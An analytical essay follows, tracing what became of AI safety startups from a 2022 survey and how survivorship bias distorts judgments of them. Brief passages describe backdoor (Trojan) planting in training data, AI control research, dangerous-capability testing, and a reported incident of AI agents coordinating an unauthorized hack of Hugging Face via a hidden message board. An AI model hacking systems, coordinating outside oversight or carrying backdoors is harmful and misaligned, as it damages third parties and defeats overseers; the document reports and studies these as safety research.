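Lack of money ended Arkose and contributed to the end of Coordinal, as it did at Conjecture. But funders have reasons for refusing. Coefficient Giving doubted the research experience of Coordinal's founder, and investors wanted products that fitted a known market. Arkose's funders may have had equally specific doubts that they never shared, so a founder who truthfully cites lack of funding may still not know why the organization closed.

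Only Coordinal's founder reported cofounder splits. The other teams may also have had conflicts, since people rarely describe them in public. Coordinal's founder gave few details and showed the post-mortem to both former partners before publishing it.

Competition from an AI lab is the easiest explanation to check, since anyone can compare Coordinal's description of its tools with Claude Code. It probably mattered more than the splits, because even a united team with the same plan would have been competing with a company that had far more money and trained the model Coordinal's system ran on. Arkose had no such rival, and one reader of its closure notice knew of no other group that did the same work.

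None of the four organizations says that its original idea was wrong. Coordinal's founder came closest, admitting that the idea had not worked in the form they had tried. Encultured never published a test of whether an AI's behavior in a game predicts its behavior elsewhere, and Leap Labs turned to other work without showing that one engine could explain every kind of model. Conjecture's founders were more candid about their own research in their 2022 retrospective.

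The companies that found a better opportunity are still trying to win customers, so they have a reason to describe the change as progress. People who have closed an organization have less reason to promote it, but blaming funders is more comfortable than blaming the program. Coordinal's account is the most believable of the four because much of it is unflattering to its author, but the author may still have ranked the causes wrongly.

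Grant lists and public product descriptions establish most of the changes. The explanations for them rest almost entirely on what founders and staff have written. Funders' notes and accounts from former employees and potential customers who declined could help test those explanations, but hardly any of that evidence is public.

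## What became of the organizations on a 2022 list

Measuring how often safety startups close or change course requires a cohort, a group fixed at a starting date and followed whatever happens to its members; a collection of known cases is not enough. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, by Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022), summarizes the technical alignment groups they knew enough about to describe and includes their opinion of each. Larsen was then a participant in the MATS training program, and Lifland had worked at Ought. They published the survey on August 29, 2022 and last updated it on October 9, a month before FTX collapsed, so they could not have picked groups by how they fared after the collapse.

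### Which groups count and how to classify them

The survey's summary table has 24 entries. Nine are organizations or teams that started after 2020: Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, Conjecture, Encultured AI, Aligned AI and Team Shard.

A few other entries are borderline. Brain-like-AGI Safety began in March 2021, but it was mainly the work of one independent researcher, Steven Byrnes, with three others on related projects. Externalized Reasoning Oversight was one person's summer project, and Truthful AI was a research project with no starting date. A group studying the incentives of AI systems started in 2021, but within two older institutions, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The cohort also leaves out university laboratories, which depend more on a professor's job than on founders' ability to raise money.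 Team Shard is the weakest fit of the nine because it was an informal team, not a legal entity.

Each organization's 2022 agenda is the one Larsen and Lifland described. The agenda counts as changed if the organization has since pivoted, but not if it has only added a line of work. An organization counts as larger if its latest known headcount is above the midpoint of the survey's range, and smaller if below. It counts as absorbed if its members continued their work inside another institution. A spin-off is counted with its parent organization. A question mark in the table means a different code would also be reasonable.

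Most of the later headcounts are rough estimates from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), the latest full count of the field. For example, it lists 10 people at Conjecture in September 2025, but the company's accounts show 21 employees nine months earlier. Conjecture may have shrunk in between, or the estimate may be wrong.

| Organization | Started | Agenda in 2022 | Position in 2026 | Outcome |
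|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Interpretability; helpful, honest and harmless language models | One of the largest AI companies | Same agenda and larger (?) |
| Alignment Research Center | 2021 | Getting models to reveal what they know; testing whether they could seize power | Small theory group; its evaluation team is now METR | Same agenda and larger (?) |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Adversarial training; interpretability | Works on AI control | Changed and smaller (?) |
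| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Technical research; interesting other AI researchers in safety | Research, support for the field, advocacy | Same agenda and larger (?) |
| FAR AI | 2022 | Developing new research agendas | Its own research, events and programs | Same agenda and larger |
| Conjecture | 2022 | Interpretability; language models that help with alignment research | Announced its end in March | Closed |
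| Encultured AI | 2022 | A video game for testing AI | Health care service | Changed, size unknown |
| Aligned AI | 2022 | Extending an AI's goals to new situations | No documented outcome | Unclear |
| Team Shard | 2022 | How training gives a system its values | No longer a separate organization | Absorbed (?) |

### Redwood's second agenda

Redwood is the closest comparison to Conjecture, because both gave up interpretability at about the same time. Redwood started in mid-2021 with six or seven staff and planned to double its technical staff every six months. Money for safety research was plentiful, and by mid-2022 Redwood had about 20 people, including interns. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, discussed this history in detail with Greenblatt in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Shlegeris called the growth plan foolish in hindsight and criticized the research almost as harshly.

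In the first project, Redwood tried to make a language model extremely reliable at avoiding one kind of behavior. The model continued passages of fan fiction, and a second model, a classifier, had to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. People searched for injuries the classifier missed, and the team retrained it on those examples, a method called adversarial training. The classifier became somewhat harder to fool but was far from perfect. Redwood's first account overstated the results, and after criticism Redwood published a correction and an apology. Shlegeris said the team had felt pressure to look strong because it was competing with Anthropic for staff. Anthropic later built similar classifiers to stop people from misusing its models, but a researcher there told Shlegeris that Redwood's paper had not helped much.

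Redwood also ran a three-week machine learning course in December 2021 for about 40 people who wanted to work on AI safety. Shlegeris thought perhaps most of them now do, though many would have done so without the course.

In late 2021 Redwood put part of its staff on interpretability. A year later, Shlegeris spent a holiday week wondering whether the work made sense. He and Ryan Greenblatt had concluded that researchers understood models less well than their papers implied. For most of the practical uses of interpretability they listed, they could think of an easier method that did not require explaining the model in detail. Conjecture's founders had published a similar conclusion about their own interpretability research weeks earlier.

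Redwood then spent much of 2023 looking for a replacement. Some employees left because their projects had ended, and others because neither they nor Shlegeris expected the job to work out. By the end of the year Redwood had four full-time staff, and later only Shlegeris and Greenblatt remained. They seriously considered dissolving the organization and joining AI companies. Employees who asked about job security were told that their jobs were not secure at all.

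The new agenda came out of a meeting with Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. She suggested using the last 20 minutes to discuss what they would do if they had to align powerful AI immediately. Greenblatt worked on the question for two weeks, and then for months. The result was AI control, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are trying to. Two or three people completed the first major project in about four months.

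Like cognitive emulation, AI control started from the premise that nobody could yet align a powerful AI. But Redwood studied safeguards for the kind of model that companies were already building, and published experiments that others could repeat. There is modest evidence that others followed Redwood's lead. The 2025 count lists AI control as its own research category, and a second organization, Luthien, formed in 2024 to work on it.

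Redwood could also afford to spend a year searching. By early 2023 it had received just over $21 million, nearly all from Open Philanthropy. About $14 million was for its own work and the rest was for Constellation, a shared workspace it ran. The FTX Future Fund had promised another $6.6 million, which Redwood never received. Redwood did not have to find customers, and its costs fell as people left. Conjecture had raised a comparable sum or more, but it kept a larger staff and depended on sales or new investors.

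Shlegeris said that two well-known researchers, Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah, had nearly joined Redwood, and he thought either might have made the larger organization work. Greenblatt was less sure, because Perez knew less about running research in 2022 than he does now. Anyone checking on the cohort when Redwood had two employees would probably have classed it as failing. By 2025 it had 12 full-time employees, slightly below the middle of the survey's range of 12 to 15 researchers. The rule therefore correctly classes it as "smaller", but that label gives a poor idea of its standing.

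### The Alignment Research Center and METR

ARC had three researchers in 2022 and two different projects. Its founder, Paul Christiano, led the work on "eliciting latent knowledge". This work considered a model, the predictor, that forecasts what will happen in the world and acts on its forecasts. ARC wanted to train a second model, the reporter, to tell people the predictor's beliefs. Because people have to supply the training answers, the reporter can score well by giving whatever answer a person would think is true. That answer will be wrong whenever the predictor has information that the person lacks.

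Beth Barnes led the other project, which tested whether language models were capable of gaining power in the world, not whether they were inclined to. It aimed to estimate how close a model was to being dangerous, so that a company would know whether it was safe to build a larger one.

Larsen considered the first project one of the most promising in the field. He was doubtful about the second because he thought there was a 70 percent chance that AI abilities would jump too quickly for such tests to help. Lifland was very excited about both the tests and the examples of bad behavior they might produce.

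Barnes's team became a separate organization, METR, in 2023. By September 2025 METR had about 31 staff, while ARC, which had continued with theory, had four. *What is everyone working on in AI alignment?* lists among ARC's later topics a framework for "formal heuristic arguments", which draws on interpretability and formal proof. Each half kept to its original subject, so the code is "same agenda and larger", although the group still called ARC had barely grown.

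Testing models for dangerous abilities has become a substantial part of the field. In the 2025 count, this category includes METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, which together have about 100 people, roughly one in six of those in technical safety work. All three date from 2023. ARC started testing early and the others could learn from its work, but governments would probably have wanted such tests after ChatGPT anyway.

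Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* gives an example of what both successor agendas have led to. In August 2026, two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist reported on an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board. METR and Redwood are both small nonprofits, and neither had a role investigating a leading laboratory's systems in 2022.

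### Anthropic

Anthropic had perhaps 35 technical staff in 2022 and had not yet released Claude. It is now one of the largest AI companies. It still does the research that Larsen and Lifland described, and the 2025 count lists about 40 people in safety research there, more than its whole technical staff three years earlier. But the code "same agenda" is generous, because most of Anthropic's business is now selling very capable models and the survey's description was incomplete even in 2022. An Anthropic employee complained at the time that it left out most of what the company did.

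Anthropic has the strongest record of the nine on course-setting. Its work on superposition gave Conjecture and many others a problem to work on. Because it can compete, it also has access to some of the most advanced models in the world and can test safety methods on them.

Anthropic's critics object to this same growth. Larsen already thought in 2022 that the company should publish less. He guessed that its research on how models improve with size would mainly help people build more powerful ones, and asked why Anthropic did not share the results privately with safety researchers.

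Greenblatt argued that a company trying to keep up with its competitors will probably reach a point where it does not know how to make its models safe, and will release them anyway. He guessed that Anthropic's tests for biological dangers had been so weak that its releases had already caused perhaps thousands of deaths in expectation, an average over possible outcomes that does not imply anyone had died. He thought this risk might have been reasonable. He wanted Anthropic to say openly that it might impose large risks, and that it would do so because it expected to be more careful than the companies that would otherwise take its place.

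Greenblatt therefore accepts much of the argument for Anthropic's existence and objects mainly to how the company presents it. People who think another strong competitor makes every company move faster will reject the argument itself. The disagreement depends on what the other companies would have done without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. Anthropic has clearly succeeded as a business, but calling it a success for safety requires a view on that question.

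### The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and Team Shard

The Center for AI Safety set out to interest ordinary machine learning researchers in the risks of advanced AI. In 2022 it wrote papers and ran courses and contests. One contest concerned Trojans, hidden flaws that make a network misbehave on a few special inputs. Someone can plant one by altering, say, 300 of 3 million training examples. Some contestants hid Trojans and others tried to find them, as practice for detecting an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to do harm. Larsen worried that people would find tricks that won the contest but would not work on advanced AI.

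The Center for AI Safety still has much the same program. Its *Compute Cluster* describes free access to 80 powerful processors for outside safety researchers, many of whom could not otherwise run large models. Its *Research Projects* rules out work that makes models safer only by making them more capable in general. The center also organized the statement on extinction risk that Leahy signed in May 2023. The survey estimated that it had 7 to 10 staff, and the 2025 count has ten, with five in technical work and five in advocacy. Ten is above the middle of the earlier range, but the difference is well within the error of such estimates.

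FAR AI began in July 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research. Adam Gleave, a member of its board, thought that large organizations were pursuing only a few agendas, while many other agendas depended on one to three people. FAR planned to lend engineers and junior researchers to the people behind these smaller agendas and invest more in whatever worked. Conjecture had also originally hoped to support many small teams, but FAR, unlike Refine, planned to help researchers who already had an agenda.

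FAR grew from about nine people at first to about 15 in 2025. It now presents itself mainly as a research organization, with work on robustness, deception and attempts to make models misbehave, and it runs workshops for other researchers. Gleave said in 2022 that FAR might eventually bring its research leaders in-house, so this looks like growth within the original plan rather than a change of course.

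Team Shard, a group of four to six people, started from the observation that the brain's reward system shapes what people care about, but most people do not simply want as much reward as possible. The team wanted to understand how this happens and use a similar process to give an AI particular values. Some of its members later helped develop activation engineering, which changes a model's behavior by adding chosen numbers to its activations. Shlegeris has said he wishes Redwood had tried such work when it was working on interpretability.

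The team does not appear in the 2025 count. The nearest code is "absorbed", since Alex Turner, one of its leaders, joined Google DeepMind, but an informal team can dissolve without anyone announcing it. This is a general problem in the field. In November 2023, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* criticized the lack of common knowledge about what people had abandoned or renamed, and why.

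### The counts and their uncertainty

Four of the nine organizations appear to have kept their agendas and grown, though only FAR AI clearly did both. Redwood changed its agenda and shrank slightly. Encultured also changed its agenda, but its current size is unknown. Of the other three, one was absorbed, one closed, and what happened to the last is unclear. No organization clearly changed its agenda and grew.

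By 2026 three of the nine no longer operated as AI safety research organizations: Conjecture, Team Shard and Encultured. Suppose the nine were a random sample of similar startups. If *p* is the share with some outcome and *n* is the number of startups, a standard 95 percent interval for the true rate is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For three out of nine, this means the data are compatible with roughly 12 to 65 percent of such startups disappearing within four years.

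Even this is probably too precise, because Larsen and Lifland listed the groups they knew about, not a random sample. The nine outcomes also provide less information than nine independent ones would, because the same funding collapse and AI boom affected all nine organizations, and several relied on the same donor.

How the organizations are classified matters almost as much. If Aligned AI is no longer active, the count of departures rises to four of nine, or 44 percent. Andrew Critch regards his health care company as a way to reduce risks from AI, so one could argue that Encultured never left the field. Counting Encultured as still in the field and excluding Team Shard, which was never a formal organization, leaves only Conjecture, or one of eight.

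The new organizations closed or changed course at about the same rate as older ones. The survey also covered seven institutions that started before 2021, not counting individual researchers and professors' laboratories. Two of them closed or changed course in 2024, when the Future of Humanity Institute shut down and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved from technical research to advocacy. That is 29 percent, compared with 33 percent of the newcomers, and the groups are too small for the difference to be meaningful.

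The survey's opinions were a poor guide to which groups would last. Larsen was very excited about Conjecture's plan to have language models assist with alignment research, and Lifland agreed. Both were enthusiastic about Refine, which ended two months later after a single cohort. They were judging how promising the ideas were rather than whether the organizations would survive, but a donor reading the survey for advice might easily have confused the two.

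### Who the survey missed

Larsen and Lifland acknowledged that they knew little about academic work and had certainly left people out. The 2025 count includes at least seven organizations outside universities that date from 2021 or 2022 and are missing from the survey's table: Lakera, a security company; MATS, in which Larsen was taking part; Constellation; Apart Research; the forecasting group Epoch AI; PIBBSS, which brings in researchers from other disciplines; and Dovetail Research. Several trained people or studied trends, so they may have been outside the scope of a survey of alignment research.

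Some have done well, including Apart Research, whose *About* page reports more than 8,700 participants in its weekend research events and over 60 publications. It now focuses on how AI might manipulate people. None of the seven had closed by September 2025. If all seven are still operating, adding them to the cohort would lower the share that left the field from three of nine to three of 16, or 19 percent.

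But that correction would be misleading, because all seven names come from the 2025 count, which favors groups that survived and omits Encultured and Team Shard. A startup that opened in 2021 and closed before August 2022 would probably be missing from both lists, as would one that opened soon after the survey and closed within a year or two.

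## How survivorship bias distorts judgments about newcomers

Adding seven surviving groups to the 2022 cohort would have made safety startups look more durable than they were. The same error, judging a whole group by its still-visible members, also distorts judgments about whether a newcomer can set a field's course. Someone thinking of founding a safety organization in 2026 has heard of Anthropic and probably METR, but may never have heard of Arkose or Coordinal.

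### The share of course-setters among survivors

Suppose a share p of new organizations set their field's course. These survive to some later date with probability a, and the others survive with probability b. Out of N entrants, Npa are surviving course-setters and N(1 − p)b are other survivors. N cancels, so the share of course-setters among the survivors is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose 100 startups enter a field and 10 of them set its course. If 90 percent of those 10 survive and 30 percent of the other 90 do, 9 course-setters and 27 others remain. An observer who sees only these 36 survivors would put a newcomer's chance of setting the course at 25 percent, when it is actually 10 percent.

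Among all entrants, the odds of setting the course are p/(1 − p), here 1 to 9. Among survivors, the odds are a/b times as high, or 1 to 3. If a and b are equal, there is no bias, even if most organizations close. The number of closures is therefore not enough to calculate the error without also knowing how much more often the uninfluential organizations close.

The error also grows with time. Suppose 90 percent of course-setters and 30 percent of the others survive every four years. After eight years, 81 percent of course-setters and 9 percent of the others remain. Course-setters then make up half of the survivors, although they were 10 percent of the original group.

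The 2022 cohort is too small to estimate these rates, but it can show how much the bias depends on which organizations one counts as having set part of the field's course. Suppose Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center (with METR) and Redwood did, and the other six did not. All three survived, and so did three of the other six, if Aligned AI is still active. Course-setters then make up 33 percent of the whole cohort and 50 percent of the survivors. If one generously counts Conjecture as a fourth, the first figure rises to 44 percent while the second stays at 50, and most of the bias disappears.

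### Why bold plans look too good

Survivorship bias also distorts comparisons between strategies. Suppose 10 percent of bold startups succeed greatly and 60 percent close, while 2 percent of cautious startups succeed greatly and 20 percent close. Bold startups are then 5 times as likely to succeed greatly. Among survivors, however, the rate of great success is 25 percent for bold startups (10 of 40) and 2.5 percent for cautious ones (2 of 80). The ratio is 10 to 1 among survivors because cautious startups are twice as likely to survive.

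Survivorship bias can distort estimates of average value even more. Suppose a closed startup is worth 0, an ordinary survivor 1 and a great success V. The average bold startup is then worth 0.1V + 0.3 and the average cautious one 0.02V + 0.78, so bold startups are worth more on average only if V is greater than 6. Among survivors, the averages are 0.25V + 0.75 for bold startups and 0.025V + 0.975 for cautious ones, so bold startups seem to be worth more whenever V is greater than 1, which is true of any great success by definition.

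Jerker Denrell, who studies how organizations learn, has argued that much popular business advice makes this mistake. Krakovsky (2004) describes how the idea came to him at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and could win support when most people were skeptical. Denrell thought a founder would also need these qualities "to fail spectacularly", since a bad project loses the most money when its founder refuses to give up and persuades others to fund it.

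Denrell expects risky strategies to produce very good or very bad results and conservative ones to produce average results. Suppose a risky firm is equally likely to gain or lose £10 million, while a conservative firm breaks even. Neither strategy is better on average, but if the firms that lose money close, every risky firm left to study has gained £10 million.

Anthropic and Conjecture both raised commercial money, planned to train their own language models and made interpretability a main part of their research. Anyone who studied only the companies still operating in late 2026 would see that Anthropic grew enormously and might conclude that this was a good plan. They would miss that Conjecture had the same plan and ran short of money.

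Knowing about the bias does not seem to be enough to correct for it. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) asked 1,317 participants to bet on whether a college graduate or a dropout was more likely to have founded a billion-dollar company. Some first saw five successful founders who had graduated, and others saw five who had dropped out. Both lists used the same five companies, each of which had a founder of each kind. Participants had to confirm that they understood the examples were selective, and they could win a dollar for a correct bet.

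Of those who saw graduates, 87 percent bet on the graduate, compared with 32 percent of those who saw dropouts and 47 percent of those who saw no examples. Most were at least fairly confident, and many invented a causal explanation, such as graduates' persistence or dropouts' creativity. A bet between two options probably exaggerates how far beliefs moved, since a slight change of mind can reverse it. But participants who saw opposite examples also reported confidence in opposite directions.

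### What vanished mutual funds reveal

Finance researchers can measure survivorship bias better than most, because mutual funds report returns until they close. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covers 2,071 American stock funds from 1962 to 1995. By the end of that period, 725 had disappeared, mostly through mergers and liquidations. Those funds had underperformed the survivors by about 4 percent a year.

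Leaving out closed funds raised the apparent average return by only 0.07 percent a year in one-year samples, but by about 1 percent in samples longer than 15 years. Funds tend to close after several bad years, so a short sample still includes many poor performers that have yet to close. Safety startups can be in the same position. Conjecture's cash was falling fast in 2024, but a list made at the end of that year would have included it among the survivors.

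Other researchers had reached similar figures with different data. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Carhart (1997) cited estimates of 1.4 percent a year from Burton Malkiel, 0.8 percent from Stephen Brown and William Goetzmann, and between zero and 2 percent from a third team. One percentage point a year is a lot for an investor, since over 15 years a return of 7 percent instead of 6 makes the final sum about 15 percent larger.

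The fund records also support Denrell's point about risk. Aggressive growth funds closed at a rate of 4.5 percent a year, compared with 2.9 percent for long-term growth funds. At those rates, about 37 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second would close within ten years.

Wealth Professional's *Active managers struggle again as SPIVA Canada data shows benchmarks still winning* reports that 47.1 percent of Canadian stock funds merged or closed within a decade, so a list of today's funds would omit nearly half of those that existed ten years ago. Among American stock funds, 23 percent of the worst-performing quarter merged or closed within five years, compared with 10 percent of the best-performing quarter, according to S&P Global's *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*.

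If 10 percent of startups were course-setters and survived at the rate of the best funds, while the rest survived at the rate of the worst, course-setters would make up 11.5 percent of the survivors. The earlier example, with survival rates of 90 and 30 percent, assumes a much stronger link between success and survival. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for safety startups, because no one records an organization's influence each year the way funds record monthly returns.

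### When closed organizations look worse than they were

Correcting for survivorship bias can lead to the opposite mistake of treating every closure as proof that an organization achieved nothing. A similar problem affects fund data. A fund may close after losses that were partly bad luck, so its record ends before its luck might improve. In *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, Linnainmaa (2010) estimated that this makes fund managers as a group look worse than they are by about 1 percent a year. After correcting for it, he still found that most managers failed to earn back their fees, so bad luck explained only part of their poor results.

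If Redwood's last two employees had dissolved it in 2023, as they considered doing, people would remember it for a disappointing project on fan fiction and a failed growth plan. Conjecture's record does end at a low point, and it had some bad luck when the largest funder of new safety groups collapsed seven months after Conjecture launched. But Conjecture operated for more than three years after that and never published a test of cognitive emulation, so bad luck is at most a partial explanation.

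Conjecture's influence also continued through later work on sparse autoencoders and through ControlAI. An observer who recorded only that Conjecture closed in 2026 would credit all of this to other organizations.

Following people also introduces survivorship bias. Seven former members of Conjecture are easy to trace because they publish research, run organizations or appear in the press. The company had 25 employees at the end of 2023, and more must have worked there over the years. Those who left the field or took ordinary jobs are much harder to find, so the seven probably give too favorable an impression of what became of the staff.

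People also like to think that failure leads to success. Kellogg Insight's *Why We Shouldn’t Romanticize Failure* cites a study in which scientists who narrowly missed an important grant later did better than those who narrowly won it. But it also describes research that tested whether people overestimate how often success follows failure, and the title implies that they do. The former Conjecture researchers who did well might have done just as well without working at a company that closed.

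### Forgotten agendas and silent failures

Surviving organizations also have failures that are easy to overlook. Redwood is now known for AI control, not for the adversarial training and interpretability work it gave up. Customers of Encultured's health care service have no reason to ask about its earlier video game. Counting both organizations as survivors leaves out the agendas they dropped, which failed or at least no longer seemed worth pursuing to their founders.

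Conjecture lasted about four years, but it pursued its founding agenda for less than eleven months, from April 2022 to February 2023. Someone who checked in 2024 only whether the company still existed would have missed that it had given up its original research.

An organization can also look more successful if observers judge it by a goal it adopted later. Mutual funds have similarly changed their stated objectives, and with them the funds they compete against. Carhart, Carpenter and their co-authors therefore reconstructed each fund's objective year by year and ignored brief changes. A history of safety startups needs a similar yearly record of each organization's aims, because its website describes its current aims, which may differ from its original ones.

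The failures that people remember may not be typical either, because well-documented groups may have closed for different reasons than groups that left few records. Conjecture published a retrospective after eight months, critics wrote about it at length, and British law required it to file accounts. Coordinal's founder wrote a detailed post-mortem. Aligned AI and Orthogonal have announced nothing, and other groups may have disappeared without leaving even a website.

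The formula for survivors also applies to closed startups. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60 of 100 closed startups ran out of money and 40 closed because their idea did not work. Founders in the first group can blame funders, so half of those startups publish post-mortems, compared with only 10 percent of the second group. That produces 30 post-mortems about money and 4 about ideas, so lack of money accounts for 88 percent of the published explanations but only 60 percent of the closures. The published explanations from real safety startups also lean toward money.

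Even careful researchers lose track of the smallest failures. Carhart and colleagues could not find exact closing dates for 250 of their 725 vanished funds. For 53 of these they found no returns at all, often because the funds were too small to appear in any published source. They warned that their "complete" sample therefore still had some survivorship bias.

Conjecture's large team and venture funding make it a poor guide to how a two-person project fails. Most people probably underestimate how many of these small projects fail. *The Failure Gap* (Eskreis-Winkler, 2026) found that people are unaware of many failures around them, partly because others report failure less often than success.

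### Would Conjecture's ideas have appeared anyway?

The claim that Conjecture influenced the field implies that something would have been different without it. Publishing an idea first adds little if others would have published it the next month, even if everyone later cites the first paper. The same standard applies to successful organizations, such as ARC with its early tests for dangerous abilities.

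Sharkey's estimate that Conjecture's report on sparse autoencoders saved up to four months is plausible, and a figure of several years would be hard to defend, because Anthropic was already working on the problem. Conjecture reported its result on artificial data about ten months before Anthropic published its own study, but convincing results on real language models appeared only weeks before Anthropic's. Neither interval measures Conjecture's contribution exactly, because without the report Anthropic might have taken longer or might have published at the same time.

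The essay on simulators is harder to assess. Anthropic's "persona selection model" credited five sources besides janus, which suggests the view would have emerged without the essay, though perhaps with less memorable terms. The infohazard policy was more distinctive, but Orthogonal is the only organization known to have cited it as a precedent.

Developers now often put language models inside programs that limit the models' access and record their steps, which resembles part of Conjecture's plan for cognitive emulation. But developers had strong commercial reasons to do this, and there is no public evidence that they got the idea from Conjecture. The resemblance doesn't show that Conjecture set the field's course, since it could have been right early without anyone else noticing.

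Conjecture may have made more difference to political campaigning, through ControlAI. Some campaign against building superintelligence would have existed without Conjecture, since PauseAI started in the same year, but ControlAI recruited lawmakers faster than most of the campaigns its evaluators compared it with. ControlAI's founder started it while at Conjecture but might have done so from another job, so Conjecture deserves only some of the credit for ControlAI's results.

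A full assessment of Conjecture would also subtract what its staff and money would have achieved elsewhere. Ethan Perez raised this point in 2022 when he asked why the founders had not joined an existing laboratory. Some of Conjecture's researchers could have done similar work at Redwood or Anthropic. Others lacked a background in machine learning research, and an established laboratory might have turned them down. The money is easier to judge because several investors did not regularly donate to AI safety and would probably have put it into other technology companies.

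### Startup survival and experiments on pivoting

Research on ordinary startups offers a rough comparison. In *Learning From Failure*, Thornhill and Amit (2012) note that firms are most at risk when they are young and small. Their data on 339 Canadian bankruptcies suggest that young firms often fail because their managers lack general knowledge or financial skill, while older ones fail because they cannot adapt to changes around them. Conjecture partly fits both descriptions. It spent too much for its income, and AI agents improved while it was still selling tools for building automations step by step.

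A study of bankrupt firms can only compare failures with one another. If surviving young firms have equally inexperienced managers, inexperience does not explain why others fail. Likewise, persistence does not explain why some firms succeed if the ones that failed were just as persistent.

Randomized trials avoid this problem because researchers choose the groups before anyone knows the outcome. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four trials covering 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London. All the founders received business training. Half also learned to state a theory of why their business should work, derive predictions from it and test them. One founder who sold electronics believed that customers cared about solving a problem, not about technical details. He advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular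 devices, and they sold much better than cards advertised in the usual way.

The researchers followed most of the firms for up to 16 months and the London firms for 9, and 34 percent of all the firms gave up their projects in that time. If 34 percent of the remaining firms had stopped every 16 months, 29 percent would have been left after four years, compared with about two-thirds of the 2022 cohort. The comparison favors the safety startups because many of the firms in the trials were little more than an idea, whereas Larsen and Lifland listed only groups that already had visible work, several of which had large grants.

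Founders who learned the scientific method were 9.8 percentage points more likely to stop, and stopped about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. They were also 8.3 points more likely to make exactly one radical pivot, meaning a major change in what they offered or to whom, and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. Camuffo and colleagues think the training made founders more doubtful of weak ideas and better at choosing what to try next.

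The trained founders earned about €7,000 more on average, including those who had stopped. This is weaker evidence than the results on stopping, because many firms earned nothing and one earned almost €1.5 million. When the researchers analyzed the four trials separately, the gain was statistically clear in only one. Still, the trials are good evidence that a higher closure rate can accompany better decisions. An observer who treated every closure as a failure would have concluded that the training did harm.

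Conjecture made one radical change to its research and at least two to its products. By the standard of these trials, the reasons for the changes matter more than their number. The founders had evidence in 2022 that their interpretability work was not producing what they wanted, and they acted on it within months. They then spent about three years on cognitive emulation without publishing a test that could have shown they should stop. A research company has to create such tests because it lacks the monthly feedback that an ordinary business gets from revenue.

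### Better records

The most direct remedy is to choose a cohort before the outcomes are known. *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 1996) followed every fund that existed at the end of 1976. When one fund merged into another, the study used the merger terms to calculate what its investors received. A comparable study of safety startups would keep following the work of a group like Team Shard after its members joined a larger institution.

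Grant lists are a good starting point for building a cohort, because funders publish names before anyone knows how the projects will turn out. The FTX Future Fund listed 76 AI awards by June 2022, including many to people and groups too small for any survey. The fund's collapse makes its recipients unusual, so a researcher would also want lists from other funders and years. Company registers could add startups that never received a grant. Requiring a minimum lifetime would again exclude the earliest failures.

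Even a complete list of groups would give imprecise estimates. If 10 percent of the 33 technical groups known to have been founded from 2021 to 2023 had set the field's direction, the margin of error in estimating the success rate of similar groups would be about 10 percentage points either way. Researchers would also have to combine groups founded in different years, even though conditions for founders changed greatly between 2022 and 2026.

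Researchers could also record what happened to ideas and people, as well as organizations. For each idea, they could note when others first used it, when someone else independently produced something similar, and what the people who adopted it say they would have done otherwise. One of Conjecture's defenders said in 2023 that its work had led several independent researchers to change their plans. Interviews with those researchers at the time would have been better evidence of influence than citations are now. The list of people should include every employee, not just those who became prominent.

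Funders could also pay for post-mortems. Arkose closed with little cash and no clear explanation from the donors who had refused it. A small final grant could have paid its staff to document the program, and the funders could have added their reasons for refusing. Founders have to find new jobs and may not want to criticize former partners, so some of these accounts would have to stay confidential for a time. Post-mortems would be more useful if founders had written down at the start what they expected to achieve and what result would make them stop.

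Post-mortems will not help much if readers see them only one at a time. A repeat of Lifchits and colleagues' experiment could test whether showing a success next to a similar failure corrects people's beliefs better than a warning does. Denrell has also pointed out that people describe the same behavior differently once they know the result, calling a decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it failed. Assessments written beforehand, such as Larsen and Lifland's 2022 opinions of each group, are valuable partly because the result could not affect their wording.

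### Do a few great successes justify many failures?

Venture investors accept that most of their companies will fail because one large success can repay all the losses. Conjecture's defenders made a similar argument for its research, and it may be a good one for AI safety as a whole. If an organization has even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe, donors should not reject it just because it will probably close.

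The argument for funding bold startups depends on how likely a great success is, and survivorship bias inflates that estimate. Suppose each startup costs one unit of money. If a quarter of them succeed greatly, each success has to be worth more than 4 units to cover the total cost. If only 10 percent do, each has to be worth more than 10. If half of those successes would have happened anyway, each of the others has to be worth more than 20. The portfolio may still be worthwhile at that threshold, but a donor who looked only at survivors would have thought 4 units per success was enough.

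A venture investor can lose only the money invested, but a safety startup can also do harm, such as speeding up the race between AI companies or giving policymakers bad advice. Suppose 100 startups cost 100 units and produce 10 great successes worth 20 units each, for a net gain of 100. If five of the others each do 20 units of harm, that gain disappears. The critics feared that Conjecture would do such harm by training larger models. It never did, but donors have to consider the possibility when they choose whom to fund.

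Portfolios also work best when the bets do not all fail together. If 30 startups each have an independent 10 percent chance of great success, the probability that at least one achieves it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. The startups of 2022 were not independent, because many shared donors and all went through the same two shocks that November.

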